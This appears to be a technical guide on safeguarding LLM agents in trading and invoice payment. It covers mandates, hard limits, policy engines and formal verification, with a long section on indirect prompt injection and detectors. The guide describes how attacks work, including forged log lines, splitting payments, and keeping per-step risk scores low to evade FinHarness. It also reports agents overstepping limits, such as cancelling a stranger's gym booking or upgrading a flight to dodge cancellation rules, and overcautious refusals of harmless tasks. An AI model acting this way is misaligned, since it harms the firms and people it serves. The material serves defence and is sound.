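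Many agents declined to trade, citing fees, although this does not prove that fees decided the matter. These refusals became less common when the prompt compared the 2.3% fee with daily price moves of 10% to 50%. The order of instructions also affected whether exceptions worked. The prompt allowed a high-priority strategy to override the general advice on pacing, but when this exception came after the advice, the advice still blocked 68.6% of observations. The team moved the exceptions to the front.

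The team told agents to do nothing on at least a set share of turns, which varied with the activity slider. These minimums were meant as loose guidance, but the agents treated them as targets. At the highest activity setting, they traded on 8.3% of turns, compared with 12.9% one level lower and 10.7% at the middle setting. Some agents also read "allocate up to 33%" as an instruction to hold exactly a third in each token, and kept trading to restore the balance.

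**Misread token rules.** The contest regularly eliminated the token with the lowest market value and compensated its holders with a share of the leading token. When a token called DOGPANTS crashed before elimination, agents placed 4,938 sell orders in three hours, although holding could have paid more. The team rewrote the prompt to describe the payout first instead of the price crash, but did not tell the agents to hold. In the affected test group, the share of capital invested then rose from 42.9% to 78.0%. This figure measures willingness to invest, not whether the agents made better decisions about eliminated tokens.

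Better wording in the instructions did not fix every problem. On DXAP, agents traded with borrowed money, mostly in simulated accounts, and a position closed automatically once losses had used up most of its collateral. The team required agents to calculate how far the price could move before this happened. Agents did so in 45% of new trades but did not make those trades smaller. Of the trades with the calculation, 5.8% ended in forced closure, compared with 1.2% of those without it. The calculation probably did not cause the losses, since agents may have included it mainly when they were already taking more risk. Barton and colleagues recommend that the order software set the size of the trade instead.

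### Writing a checkable mandate

A mandate is what a customer or firm has authorised the agent to do. It is checkable if a clerk or a program could tell from the records whether the agent followed each line. "Outperform the market" is not checkable, because it specifies no permitted tokens, no condition for selling and no limit on risk. Barton and colleagues treat such cases as faults in the mandate rather than the model. They suggest that the software should ask the user about them before the agent starts, and also about contradictions, such as an instruction to hold a token permanently when the user has set the slider for short holding periods.

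In the contest, users who gave concrete instructions, specifying exit conditions or changes to settings, made a profit 4.2 times as often as those who asked the agent to outperform or pick winners. The follow-up paper describes the 4.2 figure differently, as a comparison between the concrete group and the median. Among 87 owners who used only the sliders and strategy forms, not the chat, 41% finished in profit, compared with 16.2% of all vaults. Users were not randomly assigned to these groups, and people who write precise instructions may simply be better traders. The median vault also returned 0.492 times what its owner had put in, so these figures don't show that clear instructions make an agent profitable.

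There is a simpler reason to write checkable instructions, which is that the firm can find out when the agent breaks them. For the invoice agent, the change might look like this:

| Vague instruction | Checkable instruction |
|---|---|
| Pay suppliers on time | Schedule payment for the due date, or for the last day of any discount |
| Don't overpay | Pay for the quantity received at the price on the purchase order |
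| Be careful with large invoices | Prepare payments above €10,000 and send them to a clerk |
| Query odd deliveries | If no receipt explains a shortage, hold the invoice and state the missing quantity |

Checkable instructions often contain numbers, and the DX agents tended to turn numbers into targets. If the firm writes "accept price differences of up to 2%", the agent might treat the 2% as money it may spend and overpay €40 on a €2,000 invoice. The firm should enforce such a limit in code and tell the agent only what to do when the code blocks a payment.

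The mandate also needs an order of priority for instructions that conflict. Suppose a 2% discount expires today but the delivery receipt is missing. The instruction to use discounts then conflicts with the instruction to pay only for goods received. The firm should state in the mandate that the receipt requirement takes priority, because waiting loses at most a €40 discount, while paying now could lose €2,000 on goods that never arrive. Given what happened when the DX team placed exceptions last, the firm should put this rule before the instruction about discounts.

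When the agent does stop, it should state whether it needs permission or information. *DelegationBench* (2026), a test of when agents should ask before acting, separates these two requests. An agent that asks "may I pay this €12,000 invoice?" needs permission, while one that asks which of two purchase orders applies needs information. If both reach the clerk as "invoice on hold", the firm cannot tell whether to widen the agent's authority or repair its data. The firm could also easily copy the benchmark's method, which uses 48 pairs of cases that differ in only one feature, such as whether the agent moves a file to the trash or deletes it permanently. For example, the firm could write a pair of invoices that differ only in whether it can still recall the payment.

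Finally, the agent should take its mandate from one current source. On DXAP, one agent opened 31 of its 32 positions under a strategy that its user had deleted, and still cited that strategy three weeks later. Deleting an instruction from a form does not remove it from the agent's memory. An expiry date helps only if the harness stops showing the agent the old text, including copies in the agent's notes.

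### When many agents do the same thing

A clear mandate and firm limits can keep one agent within bounds, but they do not stop many agents from making the same trade. On 1 March, 1,544 of the 3,454 active vaults in DX Terminal Pro, about 45%, bought a token called FEET within one hour. The agents did not communicate, but they read the same market data, and each purchase raised the price and volume that the next agent saw.

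Barton and colleagues also counted 3,878 occasions on which at least ten vaults sold the same token within ten minutes. The largest involved 438 sales, with a median gap of 9.5 seconds between them. The agents' portfolios also grew more alike during the contest.

The researchers point out that the herd was not unanimous, since 92.9% of trades took place in five-minute periods when agents both bought and sold the same token. However, a period counts even if it has only one sale among hundreds of purchases. They do not claim to know what caused the herding. The shared model, prompt and data could all have contributed, and people crowd into speculative tokens too.

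A limit on each agent does not prevent this, because every purchase can be within its own limit. If 1,544 agents each spend their full €100 limit on the same token, they spend €154,400 together. Some limits may add to the problem. The survey *Agentic Trading* (2026) warns that agents built on similar models could trigger their stop-losses (automatic sales when a price falls to a set level) at the same moment and make a fall worse.

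Using different models may help less than one would expect. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, gave seven models the same 64 trading situations. They measured the part of each model's behaviour that the gap between an asset's price and its true value did not explain. If this part has variance σ² for one agent and an average correlation of ρ between agents, the variance of the average over N agents is

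(1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ².

Adding agents shrinks only the first term. The study estimated σ² at 0.021 and the second term at 0.010, so the variance is about 0.011 with ten agents and about 0.010 with a thousand. Ten independent agents would have a variance of 0.0021. More capable models were more alike, and whether two models came from the same company made no significant difference to how alike they were.

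Agents that act alike are not always harmful. When Ross and colleagues gave three models accurate information in a simulated market, prices stayed closer to the true value as the share of model-driven traders rose. They then gave every agent the same commentary, falsely claiming that the fair value it had been shown was 25% to 30% too high and instructing it to trade on a lower estimate. With only model-driven traders in the market, the average pricing error rose to between five and seven times the baseline. The test was harsh and had only three runs per condition, but a false news story could reach many real agents in the same way.

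Part of the remedy is for whoever runs many agents at once to limit what they buy or sell in total as well as individually. DXRG ran every agent in the market where the rush into FEET occurred, so such a limit would have slowed it. In an ordinary market, a firm cannot see what other firms' agents are about to do, so only the exchange or its regulator can act on the combined effect. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) uses a simulated market of such agents to test controls that market rules require, and reports that none of the academic trading systems it rated had implemented them.

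## Enforcing limits outside the model

A limit on an agent works only if the software that carries out the action enforces it. A commentary in SC Media, a cybersecurity publication, describes a man who asked his personal agent to move him up the waiting list for a gym class. The gym's booking system did not check who was allowed to cancel a reservation, so the agent cancelled the place of the person ahead of him and could not restore it.

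A payments department has the same gap if only the screen where clerks enter payments enforces its €10,000 limit, and the agent bypasses that screen by sending requests directly to the bank connection.

### One payment through four layers

Suppose a firm's agent has processed an invoice for 40 boxes of paper, of which 38 arrived, and proposes to pay €1,900. Four layers of software can block the payment.

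| Layer | Check on the €1,900 payment | Example of an error it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Identity and credentials | The request comes from the invoice agent, whose login can submit supplier payments | Any wrong supplier payment |
| Typed tool | The invoice number exists, the amount is a positive sum in euros and the date is not in the past | €2,000 instead of €1,900 |
| Policy engine | The amount is below €10,000, the order is open and the log has a comparison of the bank details | A delivery that the warehouse recorded wrongly |
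| Payment system | The account is on the approved list and the day's total stays below €1.2 million | A wrong payment within both limits |

**Identity and credentials.** The agent needs its own login. If it uses a clerk's, the bank cannot tell which of them sent a payment, and the agent can do everything the clerk can. Under the principle of least privilege, each person or program gets only the access its task requires. The invoice agent needs to read invoices, orders and receipts and to submit payments, but not to edit the supplier list.

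Ideally, the agent never holds the password or key. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents*, describe a broker, a separate program that keeps the password or key and gives the agent only a reference to it. The agent can use the reference only through the broker, which checks each use.

An agent can also acquire new access while it works. In one of Zhu and Wang's examples, an agent is allowed to spend $20 to rent a small computer with read-only access. The price, order and payment are all valid, but the computer comes with an administrator's credential. In finance, an agent might buy a market-data subscription whose account can also place trades. Zhu and Wang propose quarantining whatever the agent acquires until software has checked what access it brings. A reference version accepted all 20 harmless test sequences and rejected all 40 unsafe ones.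 The researchers wrote these sequences themselves, so the result shows that the design works as they intended, but not how it would perform at a bank.

A **typed tool** accepts only certain named fields, each with a set format. The firm's payment tool could accept an invoice number, an amount and a date but no bank account number, which the payment software would look up. This would prevent the agent from mistyping an account number or copying one from a fraudulent invoice.

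*SOTERIA* (He, Desai et al., 2026) attaches a contract to each tool that states what must be true before and after a call. A payment tool's contract might require a positive amount and a valid payment method before the call, and a confirmation number after it. If no number comes back, the system stops the run. This would keep an agent from marking an invoice as paid after the bank had refused the payment.

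A **policy engine** compares each proposed tool call with written rules and allows or refuses it. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, applies such rules to all tool traffic that passes through its gateway, and argues that the approach scales only if the rules are easier to reason about than the agent's behaviour. A firm using a gateway must also make sure that no traffic bypasses it, which could happen if a bank key were left in a file the agent can read.

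AWS writes the rules in Cedar, an open-source language. Cedar evaluates each request independently of earlier ones, so the same request always gets the same answer, according to InfoQ (2026). This makes the rules easy to audit. Two earlier research systems, AgentSpec and Progent, let developers write rules for agents' tool calls. They also mostly check the current call, though AgentSpec can take some history into account.

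**The payment system.** This last layer repeats the most important limits, so it still refuses a payment above €10,000 if the policy engine's rules contain a mistake. The firm can also pay suppliers from a separate account that holds only one day's budget, so that an empty balance stops the agent even if every rule fails. This works only if the account has no overdraft and nobody else can pay into it, as strangers did with Pash's agent. In trading, the equivalent layer is the order software, which in DX Terminal Pro capped the share of ether per trade.

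### Separation of duties

Accountants divide a payment among several people so that nobody can both invent a supplier and pay it. The invented firm could divide its own process like this:

- The buying department raises purchase orders.
- The warehouse records deliveries.
- One clerk maintains suppliers' bank details.
- The agent proposes payments.
- Another clerk approves payments above €10,000.
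- Two managers must agree to any change in the limits.

The firm has to enforce this division through credentials. If the agent's login can also create purchase orders, the agent can do so even if instructed not to. An agent that cannot find an order for an invoice might create one to complete its task, and every later check would then find a matching order.

The same applies to records that the agent can write, such as its matches of invoices to receipts. The policy engine should read the warehouse's own receipt, because if it read the agent's record of the match instead, it would approve a payment based only on what the agent reported.

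A second agent is a weak substitute for the clerk who approves requests. Separate credentials prevent an agent from approving its own request, but two agents may misread a delivery note in the same way. Ross and colleagues found that even models from different companies behaved alike in trading situations.

Copies of an agent also need a shared limit. If the firm runs three copies, each with its own daily limit of €1.2 million, together they can pay out €3.6 million a day. Zhu and Wang describe a similar loophole: an agent uses four aliases to sign up for four free helper programs when the policy allows one. Their design adds up everything under the same owner, so a new alias does not reset the count.

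### Pre-trade controls

Securities markets used limits of this kind long before language-model agents existed. Rule 15c3-5 of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), adopted in 2010, covers brokers that trade directly on an exchange or give customers access to one. Their systems must be designed to reject orders that would exceed preset credit or capital thresholds, and orders whose price, size or duplication suggests an error. With narrow exceptions, the broker must have direct and exclusive control over these checks, even when a customer's software generates the orders. For an agent, this means the operator of the payment system should control the limits, not whoever builds or prompts the agent.

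The EU's equivalent, a technical standard called RTS 6, has applied to algorithmic trading since 2018. Most of the controls in the two sets of rules have a counterpart in payments:

| Control in trading | What it stops | Counterpart for the invoice agent |
|---|---|---|
| Price collar | Orders far from the market price | Invoice prices well above the purchase order |
| Maximum order value | A single huge order | €10,000 per payment |
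| Capital threshold | Too large a total exposure | €1.2 million a day |
| Duplicate check | The same order sent twice | One payment per invoice number |
| Execution throttle | A strategy that repeats without end | 60 payments an hour |

Under RTS 6, a throttle disables a trading system after a set number of repeated executions until a designated employee switches it back on. If a firm still wants to send a blocked order, its risk managers must verify the order and a designated person must authorise it. This exception covers only that trade, so the limit still applies to later orders.

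The best-known failure happened on 1 August 2012, a year after most of the SEC's rule had taken effect. Faulty software at the broker Knight Capital sent millions of orders in about 45 minutes and cost the firm more than $460 million. In its 2013 enforcement order, the SEC found that Knight lacked adequate controls at the point just before orders left for the market.

### Calculating the largest loss

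The firm can also work out its largest total loss by the hour. With a cap of €10,000 per payment, 60 payments an hour and two hours until someone stops a fault, it is

€10,000 × 60 × 2 = €1.2 million.

The agent could reach the firm's daily limit in two hours. The limit therefore makes no difference if someone stops the agent by then, but it prevents a larger loss if they take longer.

The firm can lower any of the three factors, but each reduction has a drawback. At 60 payments an hour, the agent needs 8 hours and 20 minutes to pay the day's 500 invoices, so a lower rate would delay ordinary work. A lower cap per payment would send more invoices to a clerk. Detection within 30 minutes instead of two hours would reduce the largest possible loss to €300,000 without slowing the agent, but a person or a monitoring system would have to watch it more closely.

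How the software counts an hour also matters. If the count restarts at the top of each hour, the agent can make 60 payments at 9:59, 60 more between 10:00 and 11:00, and another 60 between 11:00 and 11:59. That is 180 payments in two hours, or €1.8 million if no daily limit applies. A rule that counts payments over the previous 60 minutes closes this gap.

A general limit can be too high for the riskiest payments. Invoices without a purchase order are riskier because the firm has no independent record of what it agreed to buy. If the software caps total payments on these invoices at €50,000 a day, the most the firm can lose through them in a day falls from €1.2 million to €50,000.

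This works only if code decides which payments have an order. If the agent fills in a yes-or-no field for "matched to a purchase order", it could wrongly enter "yes" every time and avoid the €50,000 cap, which would return the largest loss to €1.2 million. The payment tool should require the order number, and code should look up the order and check the supplier. Code must also subtract each payment from the amount still open on the order. Otherwise, the agent could use one €2,000 order to justify all 120 payments.

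The tighter cap holds back some legitimate invoices, because bills for rent, electricity and legal fees often have no purchase order. The firm pays about 500 invoices a day, worth about €1 million in total, so €50,000 covers 25 average invoices. If one invoice in ten has no purchase order, the firm receives 50 of these a day and the cap holds back half of them. The firm could create standing purchase orders for regular bills such as rent, so that fewer invoices count towards the cap.

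### Rules that need memory

A cap on single payments blocks a payment of €30,000 but allows three payments of €10,000. To catch the split, the policy engine needs a record of the agent's earlier payments. Cedar cannot express such a rule because it evaluates each request separately. According to InfoQ, Dogwood, a newer language from AWS, adds conditions on earlier events, such as a running total or a required approval.

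For the invoice agent, one such rule could read:

A proposed payment may go through only if either it and all earlier payments on the same purchase order total no more than €10,000, or a clerk has approved that exact payee and amount.

Suppose a €30,000 order has three payment requests of €10,000 each. The first brings the total to €10,000, so it passes. The second would bring the total to €20,000, so the engine holds it for a clerk. To hold the first payment too, the firm can require approval before any payment on an order worth more than €10,000.

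A €10,000 daily limit per supplier would also catch the split, but one of the firm's suppliers sends about 15 invoices of €2,000 a day. The first five would reach the limit, and a clerk would have to approve the rest. Adding up payments per purchase order avoids these extra approvals, and the agent cannot get around the limit by splitting an order because only the buying department can create orders.

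"Earlier payments" must include those still in progress. If the engine checks two simultaneous requests before recording either, each appears to be the first. Zhu and Wang prevent this by reserving the amount before the request goes out, so that the engine checks a second request against the reduced balance. If the bank's reply never arrives, the firm should keep the amount reserved until it knows whether the payment went through.

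The running total of an agent's payments should come from the payment system rather than the agent's notes, which a restart may erase. An agent that has used up its €10,000 limit should still have nothing left to spend if it loses its record of those payments.

### Tether: proving properties of a policy

Agents that reconcile accounts often write and run small programs. The effects of these programs are not clear in advance, unlike those of a request to a typed payment tool. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026), a project led by researchers at Google DeepMind, addresses this problem for agents that write software.

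Tether first runs each command in a disposable copy of the file system, where it records which files the command opens and holds back any message to the internet. It translates what it observed into a short list of standard actions such as read, copy and upload, and compares them with the policy. If every action is allowed, Tether makes the changes permanent and releases the messages. Otherwise it discards both.

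Tether also tracks sensitive data as it moves between files. Suppose an agent is allowed to upload a status report but not the payroll file. It uploads the report, then copies the payroll data into the report and runs the same upload command again. A rule based only on the command would treat the two uploads alike. Tether passes the payroll's "sensitive" label to the report when the agent copies the data, so it allows the first upload and blocks the second.

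The 24-rule policy is written in Lean, a programming language that can also check mathematical proofs. The researchers proved that the policy has seven properties for action sequences of any length, including that data labelled secret never leaves the local network. They also proved that adding a permissive rule cannot override an existing refusal, so a payments clerk who added an exception for urgent suppliers would not accidentally weaken the payment cap.

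Sistla and colleagues replayed recorded runs from two collections of software tasks. They compared Tether with Auto Mode, a feature of Anthropic's coding agent in which a language model reviews proposed commands:

| | Attacks blocked | Harmless runs blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Tether | 344 of 344 (100%) | 74 of 1,590 (4.7%) |
| Auto Mode, default rules | 315 of 344 (91.6%) | 155 of 1,590 (9.7%) |
| Auto Mode, given Tether's policy as text | 307 of 344 (89.2%) | 55 of 1,590 (3.5%) |

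The last row shows the difference between hard limits and soft instructions. When the language model was given the same rules as text, it missed more than a tenth of the attacks.

The 100% figure covers only runs in which Tether could observe and interpret every action. The researchers left out runs that relied on background processes or databases, and many accounting tasks use databases. They also refined the policy on the benchmark runs until it stopped blocking too many harmless ones, so the policy may block more than 4.7% of harmless runs on new tasks.

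The proofs cover the policy but not the software that traces commands. In a separate test, another agent tried to bypass Tether on ten tasks, and its success rate fell from 40% to 0% over three versions as the team fixed gaps in the tracing. Tether also cannot yet count actions or limit their rate, so it could not enforce the running-total limit described above. The tracing method slowed the experiments significantly, and the team suggests replacing it with a faster one.

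### Soteria: checking the plan first

Tether checks each action as it comes, so it may stop an agent halfway through a task. A method from He and colleagues at Princeton University and the data company Snowflake reduces this risk by checking the whole plan before the agent starts.

In Soteria, a language model writes a plan in a simple programming language, including what to do in each case that may arise. A program called Dafny then tries to prove that every tool call meets its contract, that the plan cannot get stuck and that every possible path obeys the rules. If a proof fails, the model receives an explanation and tries again, up to eight times.

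For example, a payment plan might compare the bank details when an invoice has a purchase order but skip the comparison when it has none. Dafny would reject the plan because one path breaks the rule, even if the invoice being paid has a purchase order.

The agent may still depart from its plan, and some plans never pass every proof, so a monitor checks each tool call against the rules and the calls made so far. When the monitor blocks a call, the agent can use the plan to find out what to do instead.

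Soteria broke no rules in tests with four models on 207 tasks in airline service, online retail and office work. Every other system tested broke some. With Claude Opus 4.6, the share of airline tasks completed without a violation rose from 52% with no safeguards to 88% with Soteria. Success rates on the office tasks remained low, between 9.3% and 18.6%.

An experiment on the 50 airline tasks added Soteria's parts one at a time:

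| Configuration | GPT-5.4-mini: success, violations | Gemini 3 Flash: success, violations |
|---|---|---|
| No plan, no safeguards | 34%, 29 | 28%, 25 |
| Unchecked plan | 44%, 13 | 32%, 27 |
| + proof of the plan | 46%, 10 | 32%, 24 |
| + reusable sub-plans | 50%, 12 | 38%, 22 |
| + monitor | 60%, 0 | 62%, 0 |

The proofs alone changed little, while the monitor brought violations down to zero. Success counts only tasks completed without a violation, so the monitor raises the success rate partly by definition. But blocking calls did not leave more tasks unfinished. The share of tasks completed, with or without violations, stayed at 62% for Gemini and rose from 54% to 60% for GPT-5.4-mini. A firm with limited time should probably build the monitor first and add plan checking if blocked agents often get stuck.

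The comparison with AgentSpec supports the same conclusion. In five repeated runs with GPT-5.4-mini and only three attempts per plan, Soteria averaged 50.8% success and AgentSpec 48.0%, a difference that could be due to chance. But AgentSpec averaged 4.4 violations per run, while Soteria had none.

Planning adds expense and delay. An airline task with Opus 4.6 cost $0.80 with Soteria and $0.32 without safeguards. At the same difference per invoice, the invented firm would pay about $4,800 more a month for its 10,000 invoices, roughly the value of two or three average invoices. Planning typically added 0.4 to 2.7 seconds to each exchange with the customer, depending on the model, and up to 8 seconds in the slowest 1% of cases. This delay hardly matters for an invoice but could rule out the method for fast trading.

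### Runtime verification: what the logs must contain

A firm can also write its rules in a general-purpose temporal logic and check them with an existing monitoring program. In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) did this with MonPoly, which checks whether a sequence of events satisfies a logical formula. They replayed recorded runs from existing tests instead of running agents. One of these tests, AgentDojo, measures attacks that plant instructions in the material an agent reads.

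One study tested five general rules, each requiring approval before a type of risky action, such as a payment or a deletion. In AgentDojo runs with OpenAI's GPT-4o, the rules flagged 70.1% of 1,931 successful attacks but also 29.3% of 123 harmless runs. On banking tasks, they flagged 97.4% of successful attacks and 79.2% of harmless runs.

The cause was missing data rather than the logic. AgentDojo doesn't let the user approve actions, so its logs contain no approvals. The rule "every payment needs an earlier approval" therefore flagged every payment, which a simple list of forbidden words would also have done.

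The results improved when the rule used information that the logs did contain. A more specific rule flagged a transfer only if the recipient had never appeared in the account's earlier transactions:

| Banking runs flagged | Any transfer | Transfer to an unknown recipient |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks | 79.2% | 70.0% |
| Harmless runs | 44% (11 of 25) | 24% (6 of 25) |

The harmless sample is small, but the same pattern appeared in 700 harmless banking runs with various models, where the specific rule cleared 75 runs that the general rule had flagged.

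A log is also only useful if outsiders cannot write into it. The first version of this rule accepted any text formatted like a transaction record, and planting one such line naming the attacker's account let 94% of the flagged runs pass. The revised rule accepted an account number only if it came in reply to a lookup the agent had made, and none of the planted lines worked. The change did not affect how many attacks or harmless runs the rule flagged in ordinary logs, so a test without planted lines would have missed the problem.

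None of the attack collections recorded when each action happened, so the researchers wrote their own short logs to test rules with time limits. In one log, two operations of the same device within six hours were acceptable, but a third triggered an alarm. A firm could use the same formula to hold the third payment to a new supplier within a day.

Kekatos and colleagues recommend recording 12 fields for each event, including its time, the recipient, an approval number, the source of the data and the state of the system before and after. A firm that builds its own agent can record these fields from the start, since the harness has the information whenever the agent calls a tool. This would avoid the main weakness the study found in public test data.

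### Objections to rules

Rules can be wrong. He and colleagues corrected some of their rules and added missing ones while auditing Soteria's results. Its record of no violations therefore means only that the software enforced the final rules, which may not have captured everything the airline or shop wanted. Kekatos and colleagues found a more basic mistake in their own software. It looked for the letters "ack", for "acknowledge", as a sign of approval and found them in the names of tools for the chat service Slack.

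Lean can prove that a policy never allows more than €50,000 a day without a purchase order, but not that €50,000 is the right amount or that the policy covers every way the firm can pay. A firm can find many mistakes by running last month's payments through a new rule. If the rule would have held 3,000 of 10,000 ordinary invoices, or allowed a known duplicate, the firm can correct it before enforcing it.

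Rules can also block legitimate work. Tether wrongly blocked 4.7% of harmless software tasks. At that rate, a clerk at the firm would have 470 invoices to review each month, which would take about 39 hours at five minutes each. At 29.3%, the rate for Kekatos and colleagues' general rules, the reviews would take about 244 hours, more than one full-time job. Holding the invoices for a day costs only about €200 in the first case and €1,300 in the second, so most of the cost is the clerk's time. Rules that look up a purchase order or a known recipient take more work to set up but can greatly reduce needless reviews.

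The hardest objection to answer is that an action can satisfy every rule and still do harm. He and colleagues describe a run without safeguards in which a customer wanted to cancel a flight that did not qualify for cancellation. The agent upgraded the booking to business class, which does qualify, and then cancelled it. The agent also skipped a required check, and Soteria would have caught that omission. But the published rule allows business-class bookings to be cancelled, so an agent that upgraded the booking, looked it up again and made the check would apparently have passed.

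Sistla and colleagues found the same limit with software. They also examined two collections of recorded runs outside Tether's main test, and judged that 28.2% of the runs in one and 22.1% in the other would require someone or something to assess the content, for example because the agent had made a malicious change to a file it was allowed to edit. In payments, an employee might raise a purchase order for a friend's company and record a delivery that never came. The invoice would match both records, and the agent would pay it. The firm can add a rule once it knows about the trick, but until then only the caps limit the loss, to €10,000 per payment and €1.2 million per day.

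## Protecting the agent from instructions planted in documents and messages

Outsiders write much of what the invented firm's agent reads. A supplier, or someone posing as one, can put instructions in an invoice or email for the agent to skip a check, pay another bill or forward the firm's records. This is called indirect prompt injection, because the instructions arrive in material the agent reads for its work. In direct prompt injection, the attacker writes to the agent as its user.

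### Why a model confuses data with instructions

Ordinary payment software keeps its program separate from the data it processes. If a supplier types a command into the "reference" field of an invoice, well-written software only stores the words. A language model has no such separation. The harness joins the firm's instructions, the clerk's request and the text of the invoice into one sequence, and the model bases its next action on all of it. *Kairos* (Hempel, Loose and colleagues, 2026) concludes that a defence should control what the agent does, because models do not reliably distinguish instructions from data.

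Developers can mark a document as untrusted, or train a model to prioritise the user's instructions over text in documents. Both can make attacks less likely to succeed, but they have the same weakness as any soft instruction. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* that such defences generally rely on behaviour the model has learned and give no hard guarantee.

The agent also cannot ignore every instruction in a document. A genuine invoice may ask the firm to pay within 30 days and to quote a reference number, and the agent should usually do both. The firm should therefore assume that planted text will sometimes steer the model, and limit what the agent can do when that happens.

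### FinVault: how often attacks succeed

In *FinVault*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested ten models as agents in 31 simulated financial workflows, including loan approval, insurance claims and payments. The workflows contain 107 weaknesses modelled on real regulatory violations, such as a way to get a fraudulent application approved. The agents could change the databases they worked with, so the researchers could judge an attack by its effect on the records as well as by what the agent wrote.

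The test has eight attacks for each weakness, 856 in total, and 107 legitimate cases for measuring false alarms. The attack methods include impersonating a person in authority, appealing to the agent's sympathy, assigning it a role and disguising the request in code.

| Model | Attacks that succeeded | Weaknesses breached at least once |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 6.7% | 26.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 7.4% | 20.6% |
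| GLM-4.7 | 16.5% | 41.1% |
| GPT-4o | 37.6% | 71.0% |
| Qwen3-Max | 50.0% | 86.0% |

The last column is higher because a weakness counts as breached if any of its eight attacks succeeds. If each attack on Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an independent 7.4% chance of success, at least one of eight would succeed with probability

1 − 0.926⁸ ≈ 46%.

The actual share was 20.6%, or 22 weaknesses, because many of the successful attacks exploited the same ones. About 63 attacks on this model succeeded, almost three for each weakness breached. Slightly fewer attacks succeeded against Claude Haiku 4.5, about 57, but they breached 28 weaknesses. If attackers can keep trying, the share of weaknesses breached matters more to the firm than the average.

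FinVault's attacks are in the user's request rather than in a planted document. Half are jailbreaks, which try to make a model break its safety rules, and only a quarter are classed as prompt injection. The results therefore apply more directly to a bank's customer assistant than to an agent that reads invoices. The ten models tested also date from 2025 or earlier.

Peters-Gill and colleagues tested newer models on AgentDojo, the collection of planted-instruction attacks mentioned earlier, which they adapted for groups of cooperating agents. Without added defences, 36.1% of 949 attacks succeeded against GPT-4.1, compared with 1.5% against Claude Fable 5 and none against GPT-5.5.

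A low attack success rate does not always mean that a model resists attacks. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite had a rate of 2.1%, but it completed only 27.8% of harmless tasks, so it may have failed to carry out the attackers' instructions. Claude Fable 5 refused 52 of 97 harmless tasks, possibly because it associated the test with attacks. The researchers also warn against treating GPT-5.5's result as immunity. The test used a fixed set of attacks, and in a large separate exercise, attackers who adapted their methods had some success against every leading model tested.

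### Detecting attacks

A firm can add a detector, a separate model that looks for attacks. Yang and colleagues tested three on FinVault. Meta's Llama Guard 4 found the most attacks, 61.1%, but also flagged 29.9% of legitimate cases. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-Safeguard raised the fewest false alarms, flagging 12.2% of legitimate cases, but found only 22.1% of attacks.

False alarms matter more when attacks are rare. Suppose 10 of the firm's 10,000 monthly invoices contain planted instructions. At Llama Guard 4's rates, the detector would flag about six of them, along with almost 3,000 harmless invoices. A clerk checking the flagged invoices would find about one attack in every 490.

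Some detectors look for typical attack phrases, which a financial attack may not contain. In *FINHARNESS*, Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested Meta's PromptGuard on FinVault's attack cases, and it flagged none of the 311 steps it scanned. They explain that PromptGuard was trained on the wording of prompt injections, whereas these attacks rely on tactics such as false identities and forged documents.

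### FinHarness: adding up weak signals

Jia and colleagues built FinHarness to catch attacks in which each step looks almost harmless. It works as follows:

1. Code scores the user's request for risk, from 0 to 1. A request to change records scores higher than a request to read them, and large amounts, pressure to act quickly and references to approvals that don't exist also raise the score.
2. Code scores the agent's next tool call in the same way. For example, a call that changes important records scores higher if the agent has not verified anything first.
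3. The higher of these two scores becomes the score for the step.
4. The software adds up the scores of the last five steps. If the sum exceeds 1.0, a stronger model, GPT-4o, judges the step. Otherwise the cheaper GPT-4o-mini does.
5. If the judge finds the call unsafe, the software blocks it. If the judge is uncertain, the software shows the warning signs to the agent, which can refuse, change its plan, ask a person or continue.

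In one example, a customer pressed the agent in five steps to approve a suspicious invoice for 20 million yuan. Each step scored 0.22. After four steps the total was 0.88, so the cheaper judge still assessed the calls. The fifth step raised the total to 1.10, so the stronger judge took over, and the agent then passed the case to a person. A cheap judge that assessed each step separately had let the same attack through.

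The researchers ran 107 attacks and 107 legitimate cases from FinVault. The agent itself used GPT-4o-mini throughout.

| Safeguard | Attacks that succeeded | Legitimate cases approved |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance instructions only | 38.3% | 41.1% |
| GPT-4o judges every step | 17.8% | 36.4% |
| FinHarness | 15.0% | 39.3% |
| FinHarness, with GPT-4o judging every step | 8.4% | 37.4% |
| Adapted version of GuardAgent | 2.8% | 8.4% |
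| Adapted version of InferAct | 0.9% | 8.4% |

FinHarness cut successful attacks from 41 to 16, while approvals of the 107 legitimate cases fell only from 44 to 42. But with or without FinHarness, the agent approved too few legitimate cases for a firm to use it for routine approvals.

FinHarness and the simpler method of having GPT-4o judge every step differ by three attacks, which could easily be due to chance. Sending only some steps to the stronger judge mainly saves money. FinHarness called GPT-4o 138 times, compared with 646 for the version that always used it. That version let through seven fewer attacks, so a firm that can afford the extra calls should probably make them.

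All the results come from single runs with an older, small model, so the rates could differ considerably for a current agent. FinHarness was also worse than the cheap per-step judge at stopping some simple attacks. In a larger set of attacks, it let through 6 of 24 direct injections, while the judge let through 2.

The researchers also did not test an attacker who knows how FinHarness works. Such an attacker could try to keep the average score at 0.19 per step. The five-step sum would then stay at 0.95, too low for FinHarness to send the case to the stronger judge.

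### Blocked attacks and blocked business

The adapted versions of GuardAgent and InferAct show how a safeguard can stop nearly every attack by stopping nearly everything. Each approved only 9 of the 107 legitimate cases. InferAct's judge found 43.1% of the steps in legitimate cases unsafe, compared with 5.0% for FinHarness. If a case has four steps and false alarms are independent, only about one legitimate case in ten gets past a judge with InferAct's error rate:

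(1 − 0.431)⁴ ≈ 0.10.

A firm can work out when a stricter method is worth its cost. If the test rates applied to the invented firm, InferAct would stop about 14 more of every 100 attacks than FinHarness, but it would also hold 31 more of every 100 legitimate invoices. A clerk would have to review about 3,100 extra invoices a month, which would cost about €10,300 at five minutes each and €40 an hour.

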